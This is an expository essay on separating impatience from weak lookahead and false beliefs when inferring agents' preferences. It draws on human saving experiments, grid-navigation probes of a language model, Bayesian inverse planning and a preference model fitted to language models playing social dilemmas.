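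An experimenter could test the assumption by rewarding accuracy in the measuring task, or requiring a minimum number of readings, and checking whether the errors shrink. Asking models about their motivation might also help. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) had models rate their motivation before and after each task and compared the ratings with their effort, performance and choice of tasks. The same questions could show whether models report more motivation for measuring one block than for building a tower.

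### Checking an agent's moves against its own map

Even an agent that uses all its ability will make bad choices if it has false beliefs about its situation. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to allow for this by combining tests of ability with readings of a model's internal activity. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved toward a goal through grids of walls and open squares, which it could see in full as text.

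The researchers first compared the model's moves with the shortest route on 300 grids. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. They then rotated or reflected each grid, or swapped the start and the goal, none of which changes how hard the route is. The model did about equally well on the altered grids, so its mistakes didn't come from a bias toward one direction or layout.

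Next, the researchers put a locked door in the way. The model fetched the key and reached the goal every time, so it could carry out a plan with an intermediate step. But when they removed the door and left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were toward the key. An observer might mistake this for impatience for a nearby reward. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games.

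To find out what the model believed about each grid, the researchers trained probes to identify the contents of every square from the model's internal activity. The resulting maps were about 75 percent accurate before the model began to reason. They then worked out the best moves on each map. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the model's map. The share ranged from 37 percent in the densest mazes to 88 percent in grids with few walls. Many of the mistakes may therefore resemble those of the agent with the wrong deadline, which chose sensibly given a false belief.

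This figure probably overstates how many mistakes came from false beliefs. The model had only four possible moves, and more than one was often optimal, so some matches must be coincidences. Its moves also agreed with the real grid more often than with the map from the probes (about 87 percent against 82.5 percent), so the map is an imperfect record of what the model used. When the researchers edited the model's internal activity to move the agent or the goal, its choices changed only if they edited every layer at once. They acknowledge they haven't shown that these particular representations cause the model's moves.

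Arghal and colleagues also tried to read the model's plans by predicting its next ten moves from its internal activity. Their best predictor got the next move right 66 percent of the time using activity from after the model had reasoned, compared with 42 percent using activity from before. For sequences of five or more moves, the earlier activity gave better predictions, but the predictor still got the first five moves exactly right only 7.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing. Reasoning may have shifted the model's focus from the broader route to the next step.

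In a separate test, each part of the grid stayed hidden until the model came close to it. Even GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, retraced its steps and walked toward dead ends it had already seen. Its reasoning focused on its current position, which the researchers call "tunnel vision" and attribute to a lack of training on similar problems.

These grids had no small early reward, so the study can't measure patience. But the method could help if an experimenter added one. If the model took the early reward even though its internal plan included a larger, later one, weak lookahead would be a less likely explanation. If the probe didn't detect the later reward in the plan, the result would be harder to interpret, because the probe might have missed it.

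### Keeping the plan and moving the reward

The second approach doesn't require a separate estimate of ability. In the game that offers 4 points now or 10 points three rounds later, suppose the experimenter keeps the rules the same but awards all the points when the game ends. The impatient agent should now choose the 10, because both rewards arrive at the same time. The shallow planner still takes the 4, because the choice that leads to the 10 is as far away as before. The agent with the wrong deadline and the agent told to maximize this round's score also still take the 4. As with atemporal mirrors, the calculation stays the same while the delay changes.

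This works only if the agent cares about when it gets paid. An agent that cares about when points appear on the scoreboard would still have a reason to take the 4.

Brown, Chua and Camerer (2009), in *Learning and Visceral Temptation in Dynamic Saving Experiments*, used both approaches in a difficult saving problem. Each simulated lifetime had 30 periods. In every period, a student received a random income and decided how much to spend and save. Spending earned points, but it also built a habit that made later spending worth less. The best strategy was to save heavily until about period 20. A chapter of Brown's 2008 thesis, *Investigating Psychology-Influenced Economic Models in Lab, Field, and Theory*, describes the study in detail.

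In the first experiment, 72 students in Singapore and California each played seven lifetimes, and their total points determined how much money they received. Spending early brought points sooner but didn't bring the money sooner. Students who learned only from their own experience still spent far too much at first. By the fourth lifetime, their spending was close to the best possible given their earlier choices. Other students, who first saw examples of how three people had played, did well almost from the start.

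Brown and colleagues also described this learning using quasi-hyperbolic discounting, where a β below 1 indicates a bias toward immediate rewards. Assuming students didn't foresee their own bias, the fitted β for those without examples was about 0.42 in the first lifetime and 0.78 in the fourth. The researchers assumed it was 1 by the seventh. For students with examples, it was 0.67 in the first lifetime. The improvement came from learning how to solve the problem, though an observer could easily have mistaken the low early values for strong present bias.

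### Saving for a drink

In the second experiment, 52 students played five lifetimes, the third for cola and the others for money. The researchers asked them not to drink anything for four hours, then gave them salty snacks. In the cola lifetime, every two points earned a milliliter of drink, and the periods were one minute apart. All the students had to solve the same saving problem, but half got the drink right after each decision and the other half got it ten periods later, so spending in period 1 brought a drink in period 11.

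Students who drank immediately got an average of 179 milliliters of cola, compared with 226 for those who had to wait. They spent too much in the early periods and had less to spend later. The difference of 47 milliliters is large, but students varied widely within each group. If the delay had no effect, a difference at least this large in the predicted direction would occur about 5 percent of the time.

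Brown and colleagues also used the lifetimes played for money to measure each student's skill at the problem. When they accounted for skill, the evidence that immediate drinks led to worse saving became stronger, so differences in skill between the groups are unlikely to explain the worse saving.

Limited lookahead is also an unlikely explanation. A student who looked only ten minutes ahead would have seen no benefit from saving in the delayed version, because the resulting drinks would arrive later than that. They would have spent everything right away and done worse with the delay, but the delayed group did better. If lookahead is limited by the number of decisions rather than by minutes, the two groups should not have differed.

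The immediate drinks may still have affected the students' thinking, since tasting cola from the first minute could have distracted them or made them thirstier. Brown and colleagues consider whether the first taste encouraged more spending, but know of no previous research that found this effect. An experimenter could test it by giving both groups the same small sips of another drink throughout.

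More importantly, the comparison detects present bias but not steady impatience. For a student with a constant discount factor δ, delaying every drink by ten periods multiplies the value of every spending plan by δ¹⁰, so the best plan stays the same. Even a student with a discount factor of 0.6 would therefore act the same way in both groups. A present-biased student would act differently because β reduces the weight of every drink except an immediate one. When all the drinks come later, β applies to them equally and no longer affects which plan is best.

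The impatient agent, with a discount factor of 0.6, chooses 4 points over a later 10 even if both rewards arrive ten rounds later than usual, because they are then worth about 0.024 and 0.013 to it. An agent with δ = 1 and β = 0.35 also takes the 4 points when they are immediate, because the later 10 are worth only 3.5 to it. When both rewards are delayed, the 4 points are worth only 1.4, so it waits for the 10. To detect steady impatience like the first agent's, the experimenter has to change the time between the rewards, for example by delivering both at the end.

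Brown and colleagues estimated a β of about 0.62 for students who foresaw their own bias and 0.72 for those who didn't. They first had to estimate δ from the delayed group, where it averaged 0.904 per period. This would be extreme as a time preference, because a drink in an hour would have about 0.2 percent of the value of a drink now. Brown and colleagues interpret the figure mainly as a sign that the students made imperfect choices. On that interpretation, the fitted discount factor included planning mistakes even though the experiment was designed to isolate impatience.

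The same design could work with a language model acting for a user. One prompt could say that the user receives each period's money immediately, and another that the user receives it all at the end. If neither prompt says how to value delay, a model that saves more in the second version probably isn't limited by its ability to solve the saving problem. Its choices may still depend on an assumption about what the user wants.

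### Do better planners wait longer?

A simpler way to study people is to measure planning and patience separately and test whether they are correlated. Solway, Lohrenz and Montague (2017) did this with 168 people in *Simulating future value in intertemporal choice*. In their planning task, participants first chose between two images. Each image led to its usual pair of new images 70 percent of the time and to the other pair 30 percent of the time. Participants then chose one image from the pair they reached, and that choice might earn them 10 cents.

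The first choice shows whether someone is planning. Suppose a person picks the left image, lands on the pair it rarely leads to, and wins. Someone acting out of habit picks the left image again because it was followed by a win. Someone who plans is more likely to pick the right image, because it usually leads to the pair that just produced a win.

The same people also made hypothetical choices between a smaller amount of money now and $1,000 after a delay of between a day and a year. Solway and colleagues ran 24 analyses, using different models and subsets of the data, and found no evidence in any of them that people who planned more discounted less. Some participants did the two tasks many months apart, but there was no clear relationship even among the 51 who did both on the same day.

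Solway and colleagues point out that foresight needn't make people more willing to wait. Someone who looks ahead has good reason to wait for a larger payment if they expect a secure future, but good reason to take the money now if they expect to lose their job or doubt that the payment will come. If both kinds of people are common, planning and waiting could be unrelated on average even though foresight strongly affects individual choices. The planning task may also measure a different skill, since it tests whether people use what they know about two steps, not how far ahead they can plan.

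By contrast, Basile and Toplak (2015), in *Four converging measures of temporal discounting*, found that patience was correlated with general reasoning ability. They gave 99 university students 100 hypothetical choices between money now and either $100 or $10,000 after delays of one month to 25 years. On all four of their measures, students with higher intelligence scores were more willing to wait (correlations of 0.27 to 0.30, ignoring the sign). On three of the measures, so were students with better executive functions, such as working memory and the ability to ignore distractions (0.22 to 0.27).

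On one of these measures, students got a point for choosing the later payment whenever it offered a simple return of at least 40 percent a year. Waiting a year for $100 instead of taking $70 now gives a return of 43 percent, so taking the $70 earned no point. But someone with a yearly discount factor of 0.6 values the later $100 at only $60, and could take the $70 while understanding the choice perfectly well. In real life, such a person might do better by borrowing $70 at less than 43 percent interest and waiting for the $100. The score can therefore be a reasonable test of financial judgment, but it counts impatience as a mistake.

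Several explanations fit a correlation of 0.3 between intelligence and waiting. Better reasoners may calculate the value of a later payment more accurately. Patient children may study more and so do better on intelligence tests. A secure upbringing could make people both better at such tests and more willing to trust a promise of later payment. Each explanation could produce the same correlation, so we can't tell from it how much of people's apparent impatience comes from poor reasoning.

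A correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and willingness to wait means that intelligence accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in willingness to wait, but we can't attribute the other 93 percent to patience. It also reflects careless answers, differences in wealth and mistakes that intelligence tests don't measure. An error that everyone makes equally wouldn't affect the correlation.

Statistical controls have the same weakness. When Basile and Toplak included intelligence and executive functions in one analysis, only intelligence still clearly predicted waiting. When they added a questionnaire about how much people consider future consequences, only the questionnaire clearly predicted it. That questionnaire could reflect foresight, patience or both. Controlling for intelligence would also remove any real patience that correlates with it, while leaving in the errors that intelligent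 people make.

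## Can one statistical model estimate patience and planning together?

Researchers can build a model of choice in which patience, planning errors, false beliefs and noise all affect what an agent does, instead of controlling for ability. They can then work out which combinations of these factors would have produced the agent's actions.

Evans and colleagues tried to estimate patience and planning together, using simulated people walking to lunch. One of them, Alice, heads for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut store on the way, and eats there. That looks like a mistake whichever she wanted. If she wanted the café, she should have kept walking, and if she wanted a donut, another branch was closer to where she started.

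Hyperbolic discounting can explain her route. Suppose the café meal is worth 24 to her, a donut is worth 10, and k is 1 per step. At the start, the donut store is four steps away and the café is seven, so the donut is worth 10/5 = 2 and the meal is worth 24/8 = 3, and she sets off for the café. At the door of the donut store, the donut is worth 10 and the meal, now three steps away, is worth 24/4 = 6.

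Alice is a naive planner, meaning she doesn't foresee her own change of mind. Beth, a sophisticated planner, has the same tastes and discounts just as steeply, but she knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the store. They are equally patient and differ only in planning ability.

The inference method is Bayesian. It treats each possible agent as a combination of tastes, beliefs, discounting, noise and type of planning. A prior assigns a probability to each agent before any data is observed. The method then raises the probability of the agents that would have been likely to take the observed route, which gives a posterior.

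A posterior can leave several explanations open. Under the model, Alice's route implies that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive and prefers the café, but not by enough to resist the donut. If the model also allows for false beliefs, Alice may not have known that the closer branch was open, and Beth may have been walking to a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. They asked 71 people to explain one of the two routes, and the model's three highest-ranked explanations were also the three most common among people. Another 50 people saw someone eat at the donut store twice and at the café once. The model gave a 59 percent probability that this person preferred the café, and 54 percent of people agreed. The margin of error was 7 points, so people may really have been evenly split. But a version of the model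 without time inconsistency inferred that the person preferred donuts, which is also what a count of the choices would suggest.

Agreement with people is a limited test, because people can also be wrong about what someone wants. The model includes no agents with weak lookahead, since even Alice considers the whole route before she sets off. A short-sighted agent's behavior would therefore have to be modeled as discounting, false beliefs or noise.

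### Calculating one choice

The Preference-Behavior Model, which Abels and colleagues introduced in October 2026, includes both discounting and weak lookahead. One part describes what an agent values, and the other describes how the agent turns those values into choices.

Consider the game in which a player can, in each of 20 rounds, take 4 points now or receive 10 points three rounds later. Suppose the player values every point equally, has a discount factor δ of 0.9, and took the 4 points last round. The model calculates the chance that it takes them again as follows:

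1. Value each action by planning to the end of the game. Taking the points is worth 4, and waiting is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29.
2. Value each action by its immediate result alone. Taking the points is worth 4, and waiting is worth 0.
3. Turn each pair of values into a probability. The logarithm of the odds is the difference in value multiplied by the player's precision (how reliably it picks the better action), plus a bonus b for repeating its last action. With a precision of 0.5 per point and a b of 0.5, this is 0.5 × (4 − 7.29) + 0.5 = −1.145 for the full plan and 0.5 × (4 − 0) + 0.5 = 2.5 for the immediate result. The chances of taking the points are 24.1 and 92.4 percent.
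4. Combine the two probabilities. The player considers only the immediate result with probability ω and otherwise plans to the end. If ω is 0.3, the combined chance is 0.7 × 24.1 + 0.3 × 92.4 = 44.6 percent.
5. Allow for lapses, in which the player picks at random. If the chance of a lapse, ε, is 0.1, the final figure is 0.9 × 44.6 + 0.1 × 50 = 45.2 percent.

In general, the probability of an action a is

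P(a) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × p_full(a) + ω × p_one(a)] + ε / (number of actions)

where p_full and p_one are the two probabilities from step 3. Patience appears in this formula as δ, and weak lookahead appears as ω.

The researchers estimate the parameters from the agent's choices. For each candidate set of values, they calculate the probability of each choice the agent made and multiply these probabilities together. They then multiply the product by the set's prior probability. The higher the result, the more probable the set.

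The prior favors patient agents that plan to the end, so that the model attributes a choice to discounting or weak planning only when the data support it. Its density is highest at δ = 1 and ω = 0, but it is broad, with medians of about 0.84 for δ and 0.16 for ω.

### Three dilemmas

Abels and colleagues tested the statistical model on three open language models with about 30 billion parameters each: Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8. Each language model played three games with a scripted partner and was told the partner's rule in the prompt. A game lasted one to five rounds. In each round, both players received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10.

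In the public goods game, this number was a contribution. Each contributed token returned less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the two players combined. In the collective-risk dilemma, the players risked losing some of the tokens they kept if their contributions fell short of a threshold. In the common-pool dilemma, they drew on a shared resource that grew back but could collapse. Choices in all three games also affected an environmental score, separate from the players' earnings.

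The researchers created 500 scenarios per game by varying its length, its payoffs and the partner's rule. They ran 100 of these scenarios ten times each and the rest once, for each language model and each of the 24 sets of priorities. They wrote the priorities into the prompts as personas and included a control condition with no persona.

The fitted statistical model predicted choices in new scenarios better than simpler versions did. One simpler version assumed that a language model followed its persona and planned perfectly. Another kept the persona's priorities but estimated the five behavioral parameters. A third estimated the priorities but assumed perfect planning and almost no noise. Allowing for both unexpected priorities and imperfect choices therefore improved predictions.

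These comparisons don't show that including δ or ω helped, because none of the simpler versions removed only discounting or only one-step planning while still estimating everything else. The improvement could have come mostly from precision, repetition and lapses. Setting δ to 1 in one version and ω to 0 in another would show how much each contributes.

Abels and colleagues also used the parameters fitted in one game to predict behavior in another, without refitting. The predictions were usually at least as accurate as those of a perfect planner that followed the persona. Parameters from the collective-risk dilemma best predicted the other two games. Transferring parameters this way is useful when an observer can watch an agent but doesn't know its instructions.

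A model can transfer successfully even if some of its parameters differ between games. When the researchers used a persona to tell the models to care only about the environment, the average estimated weight on the environment was 0.98 in the collective-risk dilemma but 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma. The researchers also transferred all the parameters together, so the predictions could be good even if the discount factor differed between games. They could check this by comparing the three games' discount factors directly. In the job-search study, estimates for a single model also varied widely between versions of the same problem.

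### When there is no next round

In the last round of a game, steps 1 and 2 of the calculation give the same values, so neither δ nor ω can affect the choice. Abels and colleagues used this to test whether poor planning explained a gap between the language models' choices in one-shot tests and their choices in the game.

The one-shot tests included dividing money with another person and choosing between money and a donation to an environmental cause. Without a persona, all three language models weighted their own payoff and the other person's about equally in these tests. In the games, they gave almost no weight to their partner's payoff and generally less weight to the environment than in the one-shot tests.

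The researchers fitted a statistical model to the one-shot answers alone and used it to predict play in the last round. In every game, all three language models earned more for themselves than the statistical model predicted. Since the last round involves no planning, weak lookahead can't fully explain the gap.

Other explanations for the gap are possible. The partner in the games followed a script that the prompt described, so a language model might have given less weight to the partner's payoff than to money for a person. The environmental score was in abstract units, whereas the one-shot tests mentioned donations and emission permits. Each game also had only one description, and different wording might have narrowed the gap.

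The result concerns social and environmental preferences, not patience. None of the one-shot tests offered payments at different times. The same comparison also couldn't test patience, because neither discounting nor planning affects choices in the last round.

To compare patience across two tasks, researchers need both tasks to involve choices about delay. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* fitted discounting models to rats' choices in one such task and used them to predict choices in the other. It also fitted versions that included only the next reward, to see how much the estimated discount factors depended on assumptions about lookahead. Both steps would also be suitable for studying language models.

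### How much the games reveal about patience

Abels and colleagues acknowledge that joint estimation "does not establish a unique separation" between preferences and decision-making. Their point is about preferences in general, but it applies equally to δ and ω. In the worked example, the player with a δ of 0.9 and an ω of 0.3 took the 4 points 45 percent of the time. A less patient player that always plans to the end (a δ of about 0.82 and an ω of 0) would take them just as often, and so would a perfectly patient player that considers only the immediate result 44 percent of the time.

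More varied choices can separate these players, but many choices in the three dilemmas contain no information about either parameter. If the five game lengths are equally common, a third of all decisions fall in a last round. In the public goods game, 11 of the 17 partner rules also make the partner contribute a fixed amount. Unless a player cares about the payoff gap, which builds up over the game, their contribution then has no effect on later rounds, and patient, impatient and short-sighted players would all act alike. The same is true of fixed partners in the collective-risk dilemma.

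Partners that react to the player are more informative. Suppose the partner copies the player's last contribution, and each token contributed returns 0.6 to the contributor and 0.8 to the other player. A selfish player loses 0.4 by contributing a token but gains 0.8 in the next round. It should contribute if its discount factor δ is above 0.5, because 0.8 × δ is then more than 0.4. If it considers only the immediate result, it should contribute nothing.

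Even with these scenarios, high discount factors are hard to distinguish from one another. Both returns were at least 0.525 in every scenario, so the discount factor needed to make contributing worthwhile was never above about 0.905. Whenever the partner copies the player, a selfish player with a discount factor of 0.92 has the same best move as one with a discount factor of 1, so the two could be distinguished only by how often they make mistakes.

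The common-pool dilemma can reveal more, because taking too much in one round can reduce what the resource yields later. But no payoff in any of the games is more than four rounds away, and a discount factor of 0.95 still gives a payoff four rounds away 81 percent of its full weight.

When choices contain little information, the prior largely determines the estimates. With no information, the median estimate of the discount factor would be 0.84, which might look like mild impatience. Researchers therefore need to compare each posterior with the prior. Abels and colleagues don't publish the fitted values of δ and ω in the paper or its supplement, so readers can't make this comparison.

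### Testing the method on simulated agents

The supplement also doesn't report a parameter-recovery test. To run one, researchers simulate agents with known parameters, fit the model to the simulated choices and check whether the estimates match the true values. Such a test would show whether the 500 scenarios can distinguish an impatient agent from a short-sighted one.

Steffen and colleagues ran a recovery test for their spaceship game. They simulated players using parameters estimated from people, then applied the same fitting method to the simulated choices. The true parameters fell within the estimated ranges, and the estimated planning depth was nearly always correct. But the simulated players didn't discount later fuel, so the test supports the estimates of planning depth for patient players and doesn't show that the method would detect impatience.

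*A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* provides a procedure that others could follow. For each model and dataset, the researchers drew 100 parameter combinations from the fits to real participants, which preserved any relationships between the parameters. They then simulated each combination 100 times with the questions the participants had answered. Using the real questions is important because a design can recover parameters well with one set of questions and poorly with another.

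The simulated agents for the Preference-Behavior Model should include pairs that are hard to tell apart, such as the impatient player that plans fully and the patient player that often considers only the immediate result. If the estimates don't distinguish these players even when their behavior follows the model exactly, the estimates can't be trusted for real language models.

Researchers should also simulate agents that don't fit the model. The shallow planner, with a lookahead depth of two, is an important case because the model includes only one-step planning and planning to the end. When the later payoff is 10 points, the shallow planner makes the same choice at every delay as a full planner with a discount factor between about 0.63 and 0.74. The Preference-Behavior Model could therefore fit the shallow planner's choices almost perfectly and lead researchers to conclude that it is impatient.

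A larger payoff would expose the mistake, because only the impatient agent would wait longer for it. The model would then need another parameter for intermediate planning depths. Steffen and colleagues already combine planners of several depths. With more varied games, researchers could also estimate the discount factor, which Sass and colleagues had to fix at 1.

### Games that separate the two

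*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes in its review of identification that experiments can solve problems that observation alone can't. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that observers can recover an agent's rewards, up to a constant, from its behavior in sufficiently different environments. Their result assumes that the agent plans well apart from some noise, so an experiment on patience needs environments that also reveal planning errors.

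The table shows how often three players would take 4 points now when the later payoff and its delay vary. All three took the points last round, and their precision, repetition and lapses are the same as in the worked example. Enough rounds remain for every payoff to arrive.

| Later payoff | δ = 0.82, always plans to the end | δ = 0.9, considers only the immediate result 30% of the time | δ = 1, considers only the immediate result 44% of the time |
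|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points after three rounds | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 10 points after one round | 20% | 37% | 45% |
| 10 points after ten rounds | 83% | 73% | 45% |
| 30 points after three rounds | 5% | 30% | 41% |

The delay has a large effect on the first player and none on the third. When the third player plans to the end, the delay doesn't matter to it. On the 44 percent of decisions where it considers only the current round, neither the delay nor the size of the later payoff can affect its choice. The first player, by contrast, almost always waits for the larger payoff.

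No such change can distinguish a player with a δ of 0 from one with an ω of 1, because both consider only immediate results.

Longer games would make room for longer delays. A payoff of 10 points that arrives after ten rounds is worth about 6 to a player with a discount factor of 0.95 and 10 to a perfectly patient one. The experimenter should vary the length of the game separately from the delay, so that some choices offer the same payoff at the same delay but with different numbers of rounds left. A player that understands the game and plans to the end should choose the same way in each, as long as the payoff still arrives before the game ends and the choice doesn't affect later offers. If its choices change, it may have lost count of the rounds or be planning differently in longer games.

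Planning can change with the length of a task. Steffen and colleagues found that people's estimated planning depth rose by about 0.7 moves when a round had three moves instead of two. Using a single ω for every game would hide this change and might make it look like a difference in patience. It would be better to estimate ω separately for short and long games, and to show the number of rounds left so that miscounting doesn't affect the results.

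The experimenter can also choose payoffs that make planners of different depths act differently. *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources* (Snider, Lee and colleagues, 2015) did this in a game where people touched a path of disks moving down a screen. Larger disks earned more points, and each choice limited which disks came next. A computer repeatedly changed the disk sizes to reduce the overlap between the paths these planners would take. The final layouts tended to offer moderate rewards early and large ones in the last row.

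In Snider and colleagues' simplest example, going right earns 64 points and then 16, and going left earns 16 and then 81. A player that considers one row at a time goes right and ends with 80 points. A player that looks two rows ahead goes left and ends with 97. They describe the first player as someone who "discounts the future", although it may not have seen the 81 points. A player that sees both rows but has a discount factor below about 0.74 also goes right.

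The same method could separate patience from planning if the computer compared combinations of discount factor and lookahead depth, instead of depth alone. For example, the computer might raise the 81 points to 200. A player with a discount factor of 0.6 would then go left, because that path would be worth 16 + 0.6 × 200 = 136, compared with 64 + 0.6 × 16 = 73.6 for going right. The player that considers one row at a time would still go right.

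After fitting a model to such choices, researchers should publish the joint posterior for δ and ω, not only a best estimate of each. If a player has faced only the original offer and its noise is already known, the posterior would stretch along a line from δ = 0.82 and ω = 0 to δ = 1 and ω = 0.44. Every point on that line predicts the player's choices equally well, so good predictions would not show that the model had measured patience.
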